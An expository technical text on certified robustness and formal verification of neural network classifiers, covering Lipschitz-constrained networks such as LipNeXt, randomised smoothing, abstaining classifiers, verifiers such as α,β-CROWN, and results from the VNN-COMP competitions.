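$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

If $L = 1$, moving the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than that distance.

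Suppose the highest score at $x$ belongs to class $y$, and let $m = F_y(x) - F_j(x)$ be its lead over another class $j$. Now change the input by a distance $r$. The scores change by a list of numbers $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\| \le Lr$, and the lead becomes $m + \Delta_y - \Delta_j$. Two numbers in a list of length $\|\Delta\|$ can differ by at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$, so

$$m + \Delta_y - \Delta_j \;\ge\; m - \sqrt2\,Lr.$$

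The lead remains positive as long as $r$ is smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. The closest competitor is the runner-up, so the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where the margin is the highest score minus the second highest.

For example, let "cat" score 1.9 and "dog" 1.2, with $L = 1$. The margin is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7 / 1.414 = 0.495. In the worst case, the "cat" score falls by 0.35 and the "dog" score rises by 0.35, so both equal 1.55. The length of this change is $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.35^2} = 0.495$, the same as the radius.

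To compute the radius, we only need to run the network once, and we don't need to know the true label. A deployed classifier can therefore attach a radius to every photo it receives. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that rounding can make such certificates false.)

Even a large margin doesn't give a certified radius unless $L$ is known. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and $L$ by 10, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photo for an ordinary 56-layer network. The margin is 10.2 at the photo itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same photo, a network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24.

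### Layers that preserve distance

For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on $L$. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the ReLU's constant is 1.

The product is often far too large, because it equals the true constant only when every layer stretches the same change as much as possible. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using 100 in the earlier example would shrink the certified radius from 0.495 to 0.00495. The problem gets worse with depth. If each of fifty layers has a constant of 2, the product is about $10^{15}$.

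Calculating the true constant of an ordinary trained network more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in its training kept that constant small. Designers instead build networks from layers with a constant of 1. The best choice is an orthogonal table of weights $W$, which satisfies

$$W^{\mathsf T} W = I.$$

Such a table only rotates or reflects its input, so it preserves all distances. In a chain of orthogonal layers, no layer shrinks what another has stretched, so the product of the constants is exact for the weighted sums.

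An ordinary step of gradient descent would destroy this property. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies. The first adds a penalty to the training loss, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. The second uses a formula to turn unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal table. For instance, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^{\mathsf T}$ is orthogonal for every square table $\theta$, and in the 2 × 2 case it is a rotation by the difference between two entries of $\theta$. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step multiplies the current table by a small rotation, which keeps it orthogonal.

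The ReLU is also a problem because it shrinks many distances to zero, though it never stretches any. For example, it turns both −1 and −2 into 0. Networks of this kind therefore often use other activations, such as one that sorts pairs of numbers. Attention, the operation by which transformers compare pieces of their input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its slope, like that of $x^2$, can grow without limit as the numbers grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

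In a network with $L = 1$ built in, two photos that are 0.3 apart have scores that differ by at most 0.3, whatever the weights. This excludes many functions but doesn't prevent the network from labelling photos correctly. Suppose every cat photo in a collection is more than $2\epsilon$ away from every non-cat photo. We can score a picture by taking its distance to the nearest non-cat photo in the collection, subtracting its distance to the nearest cat photo, and halving the result. This score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It is above $\epsilon$ for every cat photo in the collection and below $-\epsilon$ for every non-cat photo, so every label has a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. According to Brau and colleagues, some designs with $L = 1$ can approximate every single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. But the same construction works if we swap the labels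 of cats and teapots, so the flexibility argument still applies.

### LipNeXt

Networks of this type had long performed poorly on large photo collections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled them up to two billion weights. Its training algorithm keeps the tables orthogonal by multiplying them by small rotations, which it calculates from the first few terms of a series. Omitting the other terms introduces small errors, so the algorithm replaces each table with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

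LipNeXt has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter sliding over a single map, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the map and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some maps by one position and leaving the others in place. The activation takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which never increases a distance.

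The table shows the results on ImageNet. The ordinary accuracy differs between the two radii because a separate network was trained for each. The smaller radius, 36/255, is about 0.14.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy, trained for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 | Accuracy, trained for radius 36/255 | Certified at radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (earlier design) | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
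| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

This is a clear improvement, but accuracy is still well below that of an ordinary image transformer, which gets about 81% of ImageNet photos right with far fewer weights. Doubling the size of LipNeXt added only about one percentage point at either radius. More training data may help more. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

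The main practical advantage of certificates based on a known Lipschitz constant is speed. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that has such a constant and labels every pixel of a street scene. Computing certificates for a 1024 × 1024-pixel image takes less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than with methods based on random noise.

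### Randomised smoothing

Those slower methods have the advantage of working with any classifier, including transformers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to every number in the photo, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original classifier.

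Let $p$ be the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy of the photo "cat", and suppose $p$ is above 1/2. An attacker moves the photo by a distance $r$. To find how far the probability can fall, we consider the worst case, which is the classifier with the same $p$ whose probability of "cat" falls the most.

The noisy copies of the old photo and those of the new one form two overlapping clouds. The worst classifier reserves the label "cat" for the pictures that are most typical of the old cloud compared with the new one. This comparison depends only on how far a picture lies along the line from the old photo to the new one. The worst "cat" region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to that line. (Statisticians know this as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.)

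If the boundary is at distance $d$ from the old photo, then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $t$ standard deviations. After the move, the photo is only $d - r$ from the boundary, and the probability of "cat" is $\Phi((d-r)/\sigma)$. This is above 1/2 as long as $r < d$. Solving the first equation for $d$ gives the certified radius:

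$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. In the general version, as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state it, the radius also depends on the probability $p_b$ of the runner-up:

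$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big).$$

The formulas agree when there are two classes, because then $p_b = 1 - p_a$. With more classes, $p_b$ is at most $1 - p_a$, so the two-class formula never overstates the radius.

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues explain that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the photo, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, however erratic the original classifier is. The noise limits steepness here, as the layers do in LipNeXt.

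### What sampling costs

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the computer estimates it by counting votes. It uses a lower confidence limit, a value that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.

This limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all $N$ copies get the label "cat", the lower limit is $\alpha^{1/N}$. For 10,000 copies this is 0.99931, and the radius is about $3.2\sigma$. For 100,000 copies it is about $3.8\sigma$, so ten times the computation extends the largest possible radius by less than a fifth.

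Certification takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test photos with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photo. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues tested a method that cleans each noisy copy in several steps and then takes several votes. It took 52 minutes for one photo. Their own network, which cleans and classifies in a single step, took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

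The certificate may also be wrong. With $\alpha = 0.001$, someone who certifies 50,000 photos should expect up to 50 estimates of $p$ to be too high. Hu and colleagues argue that even this rate is unacceptable where security is critical. They also argue that lowering it takes many more copies, but when the vote is unanimous, reducing $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million takes exactly twice as many for the same radius. The failure probability can therefore be made very small with a moderate increase in copies, but it can't be made zero.

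A counting mistake can also invalidate the result. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examined the released code of a smoothing system that discards low-confidence votes before it counts the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 copies survive this filter, with 57 labeled "cat" and three labeled "dog". The share for "cat" is 95% of the surviving votes but 57% of all copies, and the proof applies to shares of all copies. Ignoring sampling error, the general formula with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of 0.82 for the wrong shares (95% and 5%) and 0.51 for the right ones (57% and 3%).

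### Choosing the noise

More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ in the formula but makes the photos harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius can't exceed about 0.95 even with 100,000 copies. With $\sigma = 1$ it can exceed 3, but many photos that were easy at the lower noise level no longer get a clear majority.

The proof compares two clouds of the same width, so we can't choose the best $\sigma$ for each photo separately. An attacker might move the photo to a place where the system chooses a different $\sigma$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified ball. Its system therefore uses smoothing twice, first to choose $\sigma$ and then to classify. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities add up. This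 takes about 60% more computation and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by a relative 17.1%.

Another improvement is to remove the noise before classification. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, is trained to remove noise, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned picture. The certificate still holds because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as one classifier. But the diffusion model sometimes adds details that were not in the photo. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to especially misleading cleaned pictures and train the classifier on those pictures.

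### The best results on ImageNet

The table compares LipNeXt with two smoothing systems from 2025. The smoothing figures use the best noise level for each radius, so no single smoothed classifier achieves a whole row.

| System | Photos tested | Accuracy on unchanged photos | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
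| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | – | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |

At radius 1, the smoothing systems certify more than twice as many correct labels as LipNeXt, but they need thousands of runs per photo, while LipNeXt needs one. The order of the first two rows is less certain. The 64% comes from only 100 photos, so its sampling error is about nine percentage points either way. The two teams also tested the same earlier method with different classifiers and photos, and its certified accuracy at radius 1 was 54% in one test and 41.4% in the other.

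In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that doesn't need smoothing. A pretrained network turns the photo into a list of features, and a simple classifier assigns the list to one of several ellipsoids, one for each class. A formula then gives the radius, using a limit on how quickly the features can change near the photo. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet that matches or exceeds that of earlier methods, with little computation.

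### How far is a distance of one?

Within a radius of 1, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the photo can move each number by only about 0.0026. That is about 0.66 of a grey level, one of the 256 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. At the smaller LipNeXt radius of 36/255, the change to each number is less than a tenth of a level.

Everyday changes move an image much further. If a photo has a sharp vertical edge between black and white running from top to bottom, shifting it sideways by one pixel completely changes 224 pixels with three values each, a distance of $\sqrt{672}$, or about 26. In a softer photo, where neighbouring values typically differ by five grey levels, the distance is still about 7.6. So even the best certificates in the table generally don't cover a one-pixel shift, which often changed the labels ordinary networks assigned in Azulay and Weiss's experiments.

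The same arithmetic explains why smoothing works poorly for the max-norm ($\ell_\infty$), which limits the change to each number separately. If every one of $d$ numbers can change by up to $\epsilon$, the Euclidean distance can be as large as $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A Euclidean radius of $R$ therefore guarantees only a max-norm radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For our photos, $\sqrt d$ is about 388. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this conversion from Gaussian smoothing gives the best certified results for the max-norm.

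With this kind of noise, the loss is unavoidable unless we know more about the classifier than $p$. A classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixels, like the false rule in the stripes experiment of Thesing and colleagues, has a flat boundary. Brightening every pixel by the same small amount moves the photo straight towards that boundary. This is the worst case in the proof, so the true radius is no larger than the certified one.

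Allowing for a change of one grey level in every pixel requires a Euclidean radius of 1.52. This is feasible, since Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their photos at radius 1.5. A change of eight grey levels, which is still hard to see, requires a radius of about 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same vote, certifying that radius takes noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. Photos with more pixels need more noise to allow for the same change per pixel.

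### Some step must flip the label

Only a classifier that gives every picture the same label can be robust within some small radius of every possible input. The reason is much the same as why only a network that gives every picture the same score is invariant to every one-pixel change.

If a classifier labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", we can turn the first into the second by changing one number at a time by one grey level. This takes at most 150,528 × 255 steps, about 38 million. At some step, the label must change from "cat" to something else. The pictures just before and after that step differ by only 1/255 in one number, so the classifier is not robust at either of them, even at a radius of 1/255. If we allow pixel values between the grey levels, the steps can be as small as we like, so the classifier can't be robust at every picture for any positive radius.

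The proof doesn't depend on neural networks. A perfect classifier would also have to switch labels somewhere, as would a person who had to label each of the 38 million pictures. The switch might do no harm. If we replace the cat photo row by row from the top, the middle pictures show the upper half of a dog above the lower half of a cat, and neither label is clearly wrong.

But the proof doesn't show where the switch occurs, and it could be three steps from the original photo. A certificate at that photo guarantees that the switch is further away. With a radius of 1, the label can't change during the first 255 steps, even if they all alter the same number. If each step alters a different number, the label can't change during the first 65,025. Certified radii are therefore useful at photos that clearly show something, even though not every image can have one.

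### Adding an "abstain" label

A classifier can also decline to answer near its boundaries. GloRo, a design that Brau and colleagues describe, adds an "abstain" class whose score depends on the runner-up:

$$F_{\text{abstain}}(x) = F_{\text{runner-up}}(x) + \sqrt2\,L\epsilon.$$

The top class beats the "abstain" score exactly when its certified radius is greater than $\epsilon$. In the example with scores of 1.9 and 1.2 and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.495. Setting $\epsilon = 0.4$ gives "abstain" a score of about 1.77, so the system answers "cat". Setting $\epsilon = 0.5$ raises that score to about 1.91, so the system abstains.

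The guarantee holds for all inputs, including noise and pictures of nothing in particular. If the system labels one picture "cat" and another "dog", the two are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. This is because the underlying classifier outputs "cat" everywhere in a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the first picture and "dog" everywhere in a ball of the same radius around the second, so the balls can't touch. The system must therefore abstain over some stretch of the path from the cat picture to the dog picture.

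The chain argument still applies to the system with the extra label, which isn't robust everywhere because one step changes the label from "cat" to "abstain". An attacker who makes a small enough change to a correctly answered photo can make the system abstain but not give a wrong answer. The guarantee doesn't ensure correct answers, since a system that always abstains satisfies it, and so does one that confidently labels every teapot "cat".

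The drawback is how often the network abstains. If we added the extra label to the largest LipNeXt with $\epsilon = 1$, it would classify 22.4% of ImageNet photos correctly and abstain or be wrong on the other 77.6%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to existing classifiers. A small change that moves a photo across a boundary can't move it far beyond, so the photo's margin must be small. A detector can therefore reject every input with a small margin, which might then go to a human reviewer. If a valid $L$ is known, the detector provably catches every successful attack within the chosen distance. $L$ isn't known for ordinary networks, so the researchers estimate the steepness near each input, and the proof then covers only some cases. On CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tried within the limit, and between 62% and 82% of these rejections came with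 a proof. At a distance of 0.5, however, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered photos. Training the classifier on adversarial examples beforehand reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

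## Proving a property of a trained network

Engineers often want to prove a property of an ordinary trained network without redesigning it or replacing it with a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the input. A verifier works through the network's arithmetic, with the weights fixed, to find a proof or a counterexample. If it runs out of time or memory first, it returns no answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

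This network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

At least one of the two terms is always zero, so $y$ is the distance between $a$ and $b$. Its largest value is 1, for example at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A verifier has to work this out from the weights.

Suppose the specification is $y \le 0.9$. Verifiers usually begin by searching for counterexamples. They start from a few inputs and change them step by step in the direction that raises $y$. The search soon reaches $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where $y > 0.9$, so the specification is false. If the specification is instead $y \le 1$, the search never finds a counterexample, and the verifier needs a proof.

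The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network. For a weighted sum $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + c$ with each $x_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the upper limit is

$$\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i + c,$$

and the lower limit swaps $u_i$ and $l_i$. In the small network, $a - b$ lies between −1 and 1, and so does $b - a$. The ReLU turns both ranges into 0 to 1, so the method gives $y \le 2$.

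This bound is true but too weak to prove $y \le 1$. The first term reaches 1 only at $a = 1, b = 0$ and the second only at $a = 0, b = 1$, but the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same inputs. In a deep network, such errors build up from layer to layer. They only widen the bounds, so the method is sound but incomplete.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the graph of the ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its two end points. It also lies above every line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

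$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{a-b+1}{2} + \frac{b-a+1}{2} = 1.$$

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. Several other verifiers use zonotopes, which similarly describe every number in the network as a weighted sum of shared unknowns. This preserves the relationship between $a - b$ and $b - a$.

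Linear relaxation doesn't always do so well. The specification $y \le a + b$ is also true, because the distance between two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum. But the relaxation only gives

$$y - (a+b) \;\le\; 1 - (a+b),$$

which is 1 at $a = b = 0$. At that point both ReLUs really return 0, but the upper line allows each of them 0.5.

### Splitting into cases

The verifier can remove this error by splitting on the sign of $a - b$. If $a \ge b$, the first ReLU leaves its input unchanged and the second returns 0, so $y = a - b$. If $a < b$, then $y = b - a$. Both cases are linear, so the bounds are exact. The largest value of $y$ is 1, and $y - (a+b)$ is $-2b$ in the first case and $-2a$ in the second, neither of which is ever positive. Both specifications therefore hold. After the split, even interval bounds are enough to prove $y \le 1$.

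Branch and bound turns this into a general method. The verifier computes a bound for the whole set of inputs. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the verifier splits the set in two and repeats the process on each part. It drops each part for which the property is proved, and stops when no parts remain or it finds a counterexample. With $n$ ReLUs of undecided sign, there can be $2^n$ parts, and since the problem is NP-complete, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

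A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the ranges of $a$ and $b$ at 0.5 gives four squares. If one input is above 0.5 and the other below, the sign of $a - b$ is known, so $y \le 1$. If both are on the same side, each ReLU returns at most 0.5, so $y \le 1$. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few of them. For a small colour photo with 3,072 numbers, cutting every range once would create $2^{3072}$ parts, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

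### Using a general-purpose solver

We can also translate the whole question into a form that existing solvers accept. A mixed-integer program describes each ReLU with a switch $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the output $p$ of the ReLU satisfies

$$p \ge 0, \qquad p \ge z, \qquad p \le \delta, \qquad p \le z + 1 - \delta.$$

With $\delta = 1$ these conditions force $p = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $p = 0$. The solver then maximizes $y$. If it temporarily lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, $p$ can be at most $(z+1)/2$, the same upper line as before.

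An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical choices with arithmetic. To prove $y \le 1$, it looks for inputs with $y > 1$. It might first assume that both ReLUs have positive inputs. This is impossible, since $a - b$ and $b - a$ can't both be positive, so the solver records the conflict and never tries that combination again. In a large network, one recorded conflict can rule out a huge number of cases. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, works this way but detects conflicts using bounds like those above.

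### α,β-CROWN

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' description of the verifier.

The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier can choose freely. Suppose we want to prove $y \ge a - b$. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two ReLUs, the relaxation gives

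$$y - (a-b) \;\ge\; (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - 1)(a-b).$$

If both slopes are 0.5, the right side can be as low as −1. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, it is zero everywhere, which completes the proof. The verifier improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

The β brings in what the verifier knows from a split. In the case $a \ge b$ we have $y = a - b$. The lowest value of this formula over the whole square is −1, at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, but that point belongs to the other case. Since $a - b$ isn't negative here, we can subtract any non-negative multiple of it and still have a valid lower bound:

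$$y \;\ge\; (a-b) - \beta(a-b) = (1-\beta)(a-b).$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives $y \ge 0$, the correct minimum. The verifier can therefore account for each split by adjusting one extra number, without calling a slower solver, and can process many parts at once. It also uses mixed-integer programs for some small networks.

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. One remedy is to prove the property in stages, as Duong describes in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. The verifier first proves that the early layers always produce values in some intermediate set, then that the remaining layers map every point in that set to an allowed output. What the second stage can prove depends heavily on the choice of set. In the small network, if we assume only that each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, the second stage gives $y \le 2$. If the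 first stage also proves that the two ReLU outputs sum to at most 1, the second gives $y \le 1$. On 140 specifications for seven networks, this approach verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers.

### Training a network to be easier to verify

A network may be robust and still be hard to verify, because its bounds are loose and many of its ReLUs have undecided signs. To address this, certified training passes a whole norm ball around each training photo through the network as intervals, and computes the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow. For a photo of a cat, if the "cat" score lies between 0.3 and 2.1 and the "dog" score between −0.5 and 0.8, the loss uses 0.3 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", even if no picture in the ball gets those scores. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that give tight bounds.

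The drawback is lower accuracy, because the loss also penalises functions that are robust but have loose bounds. A common compromise mixes the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained this way. Each network was checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test photos, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photo. Distances are measured in the max-norm. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

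| Photos and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
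| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks can label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Training for a distance of 2/255 lowers that accuracy by about ten percentage points, and training for 8/255 lowers it by more than a third.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound, because unanswered photos may also be robust. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, 60.28% against 66.04%, but if every unanswered photo turned out to be robust, it would reach 74.6% and the other network 72.6%. So even after up to 1,000 seconds per photo, we don't know which network is more robust.

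### What people ask verifiers to prove

Most image benchmarks concern robustness inside a norm ball around a given photo. The choice of photos and radius determines which inputs the specification covers, and these are only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Output bounds are common when networks replace parts of ordinary software. Some databases use a network to predict where a record is stored, and the specification limits how far off the prediction can be. Other networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and one type of specification requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. In a benchmark from the power industry, the property to check is that a network's plan for the grid never violates physical limits, such as the capacity of a line, by more than a small tolerance.

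Several benchmarks also include monotonicity. For example, a database network that estimates how many records match a query should give a larger estimate for a larger input. Unlike the monotone designs described earlier, these networks are not guaranteed to be monotone by construction, so each one needs its own proof.

For controllers, the aim is often to prove stability. Engineers look for a function $V$ that behaves like energy, and show that it falls at every step:

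$$V(\text{next state}) < V(\text{current state}).$$

In one benchmark, networks represent the controller, the function $V$ and a simplified flying drone, and the verifier checks this condition on ring-shaped regions where $V$ lies between two values. Other benchmarks for controllers cover every state within fixed limits on position, speed and similar quantities. Engineers can describe all the relevant states with a few numbers, so these specifications don't depend on a collection of examples.

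The best-known benchmark, ACAS Xu, comes from a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights each, and ten properties to check. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for possible turns. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and others never finished. Several verifiers now complete all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. They prove that the property holds in 139 cases and find counterexamples in the other 47.

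The text benchmark safeNLP shows how much a verification result depends on the set of inputs. One of its networks has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers rewrote each such question in many ways, turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The specification requires every point in the box to get the right label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 433 of 1,080 specifications of this kind and disproved 647. But a box also contains points that match none of the rewritten sentences, and perhaps no sentence, so a counterexample may not be a question anyone could ask.

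### The 2025 competition

The field has held a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and an unanswered question scores zero. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others get proportional scores.

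Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The main track had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 1,600:

| Verifier, best first | Home institution | Score, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois, with partners | 1,567 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,430 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 1,228 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 987 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 796 |
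| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 740 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 593 |

The organisers also published a second ranking, in which they accepted counterexamples with a tiny numerical error because rounding differs between computers. In this ranking, α,β-CROWN gets the full 1,600 points, and NNV and nnenum swap places. NNV had reported proofs for 190 of 200 robustness questions about CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, but 19 of those answers counted as wrong in the second ranking.

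α,β-CROWN answered about 95% of the 2,699 questions in the main track, but the share varied greatly between benchmarks. The table shows a selection from both tracks, with the corresponding results for 2026. Some benchmarks contain different questions each year, so small changes mean little.

| Benchmark | Weights | Numbers in the input | α,β-CROWN 2025 | NeuralSAT 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
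| Acas Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor photos, camera movement | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% |
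| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | – | 100% |

These figures are shares of questions answered, including those answered with a counterexample, so they aren't certified accuracies. They also depend on which photos were included. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the proposers removed photos that a simple linear relaxation could certify.

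### Why the number of weights misleads

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 1,800 times as many weights as the largest transformer in the table, yet α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 questions about it and fewer than two thirds of those about the transformers. One reason is the size of the input region each question covers. The VGG16 questions allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. In the transformer questions, every number in a CIFAR-10 photo can change by up to 1/255.

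A smaller input region can make a proof easier. In the small network, if $a$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 0.4, then $a - b$ is always positive. The signs of both ReLUs are therefore known from the start, and interval bounds give the exact range, 0.2 to 1. Even a huge network may have few ReLUs whose sign is undecided if the region is small enough. The indoor-photo benchmark uses extremely small regions, with camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

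The operations inside the network also affect how hard it is to verify, because straight lines fit the products and softmax steps of a transformer less well than they fit a ReLU. The proposers had already made the transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers. The two networks label about 60% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, far fewer than the best image classifiers.

Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but verification gets harder. For example, suppose a number $z$ always lies between 0 and 1. A ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the verifier has nothing to split. But we can also write

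$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - z) + 0.5,$$

which contains two ReLUs of undecided sign.
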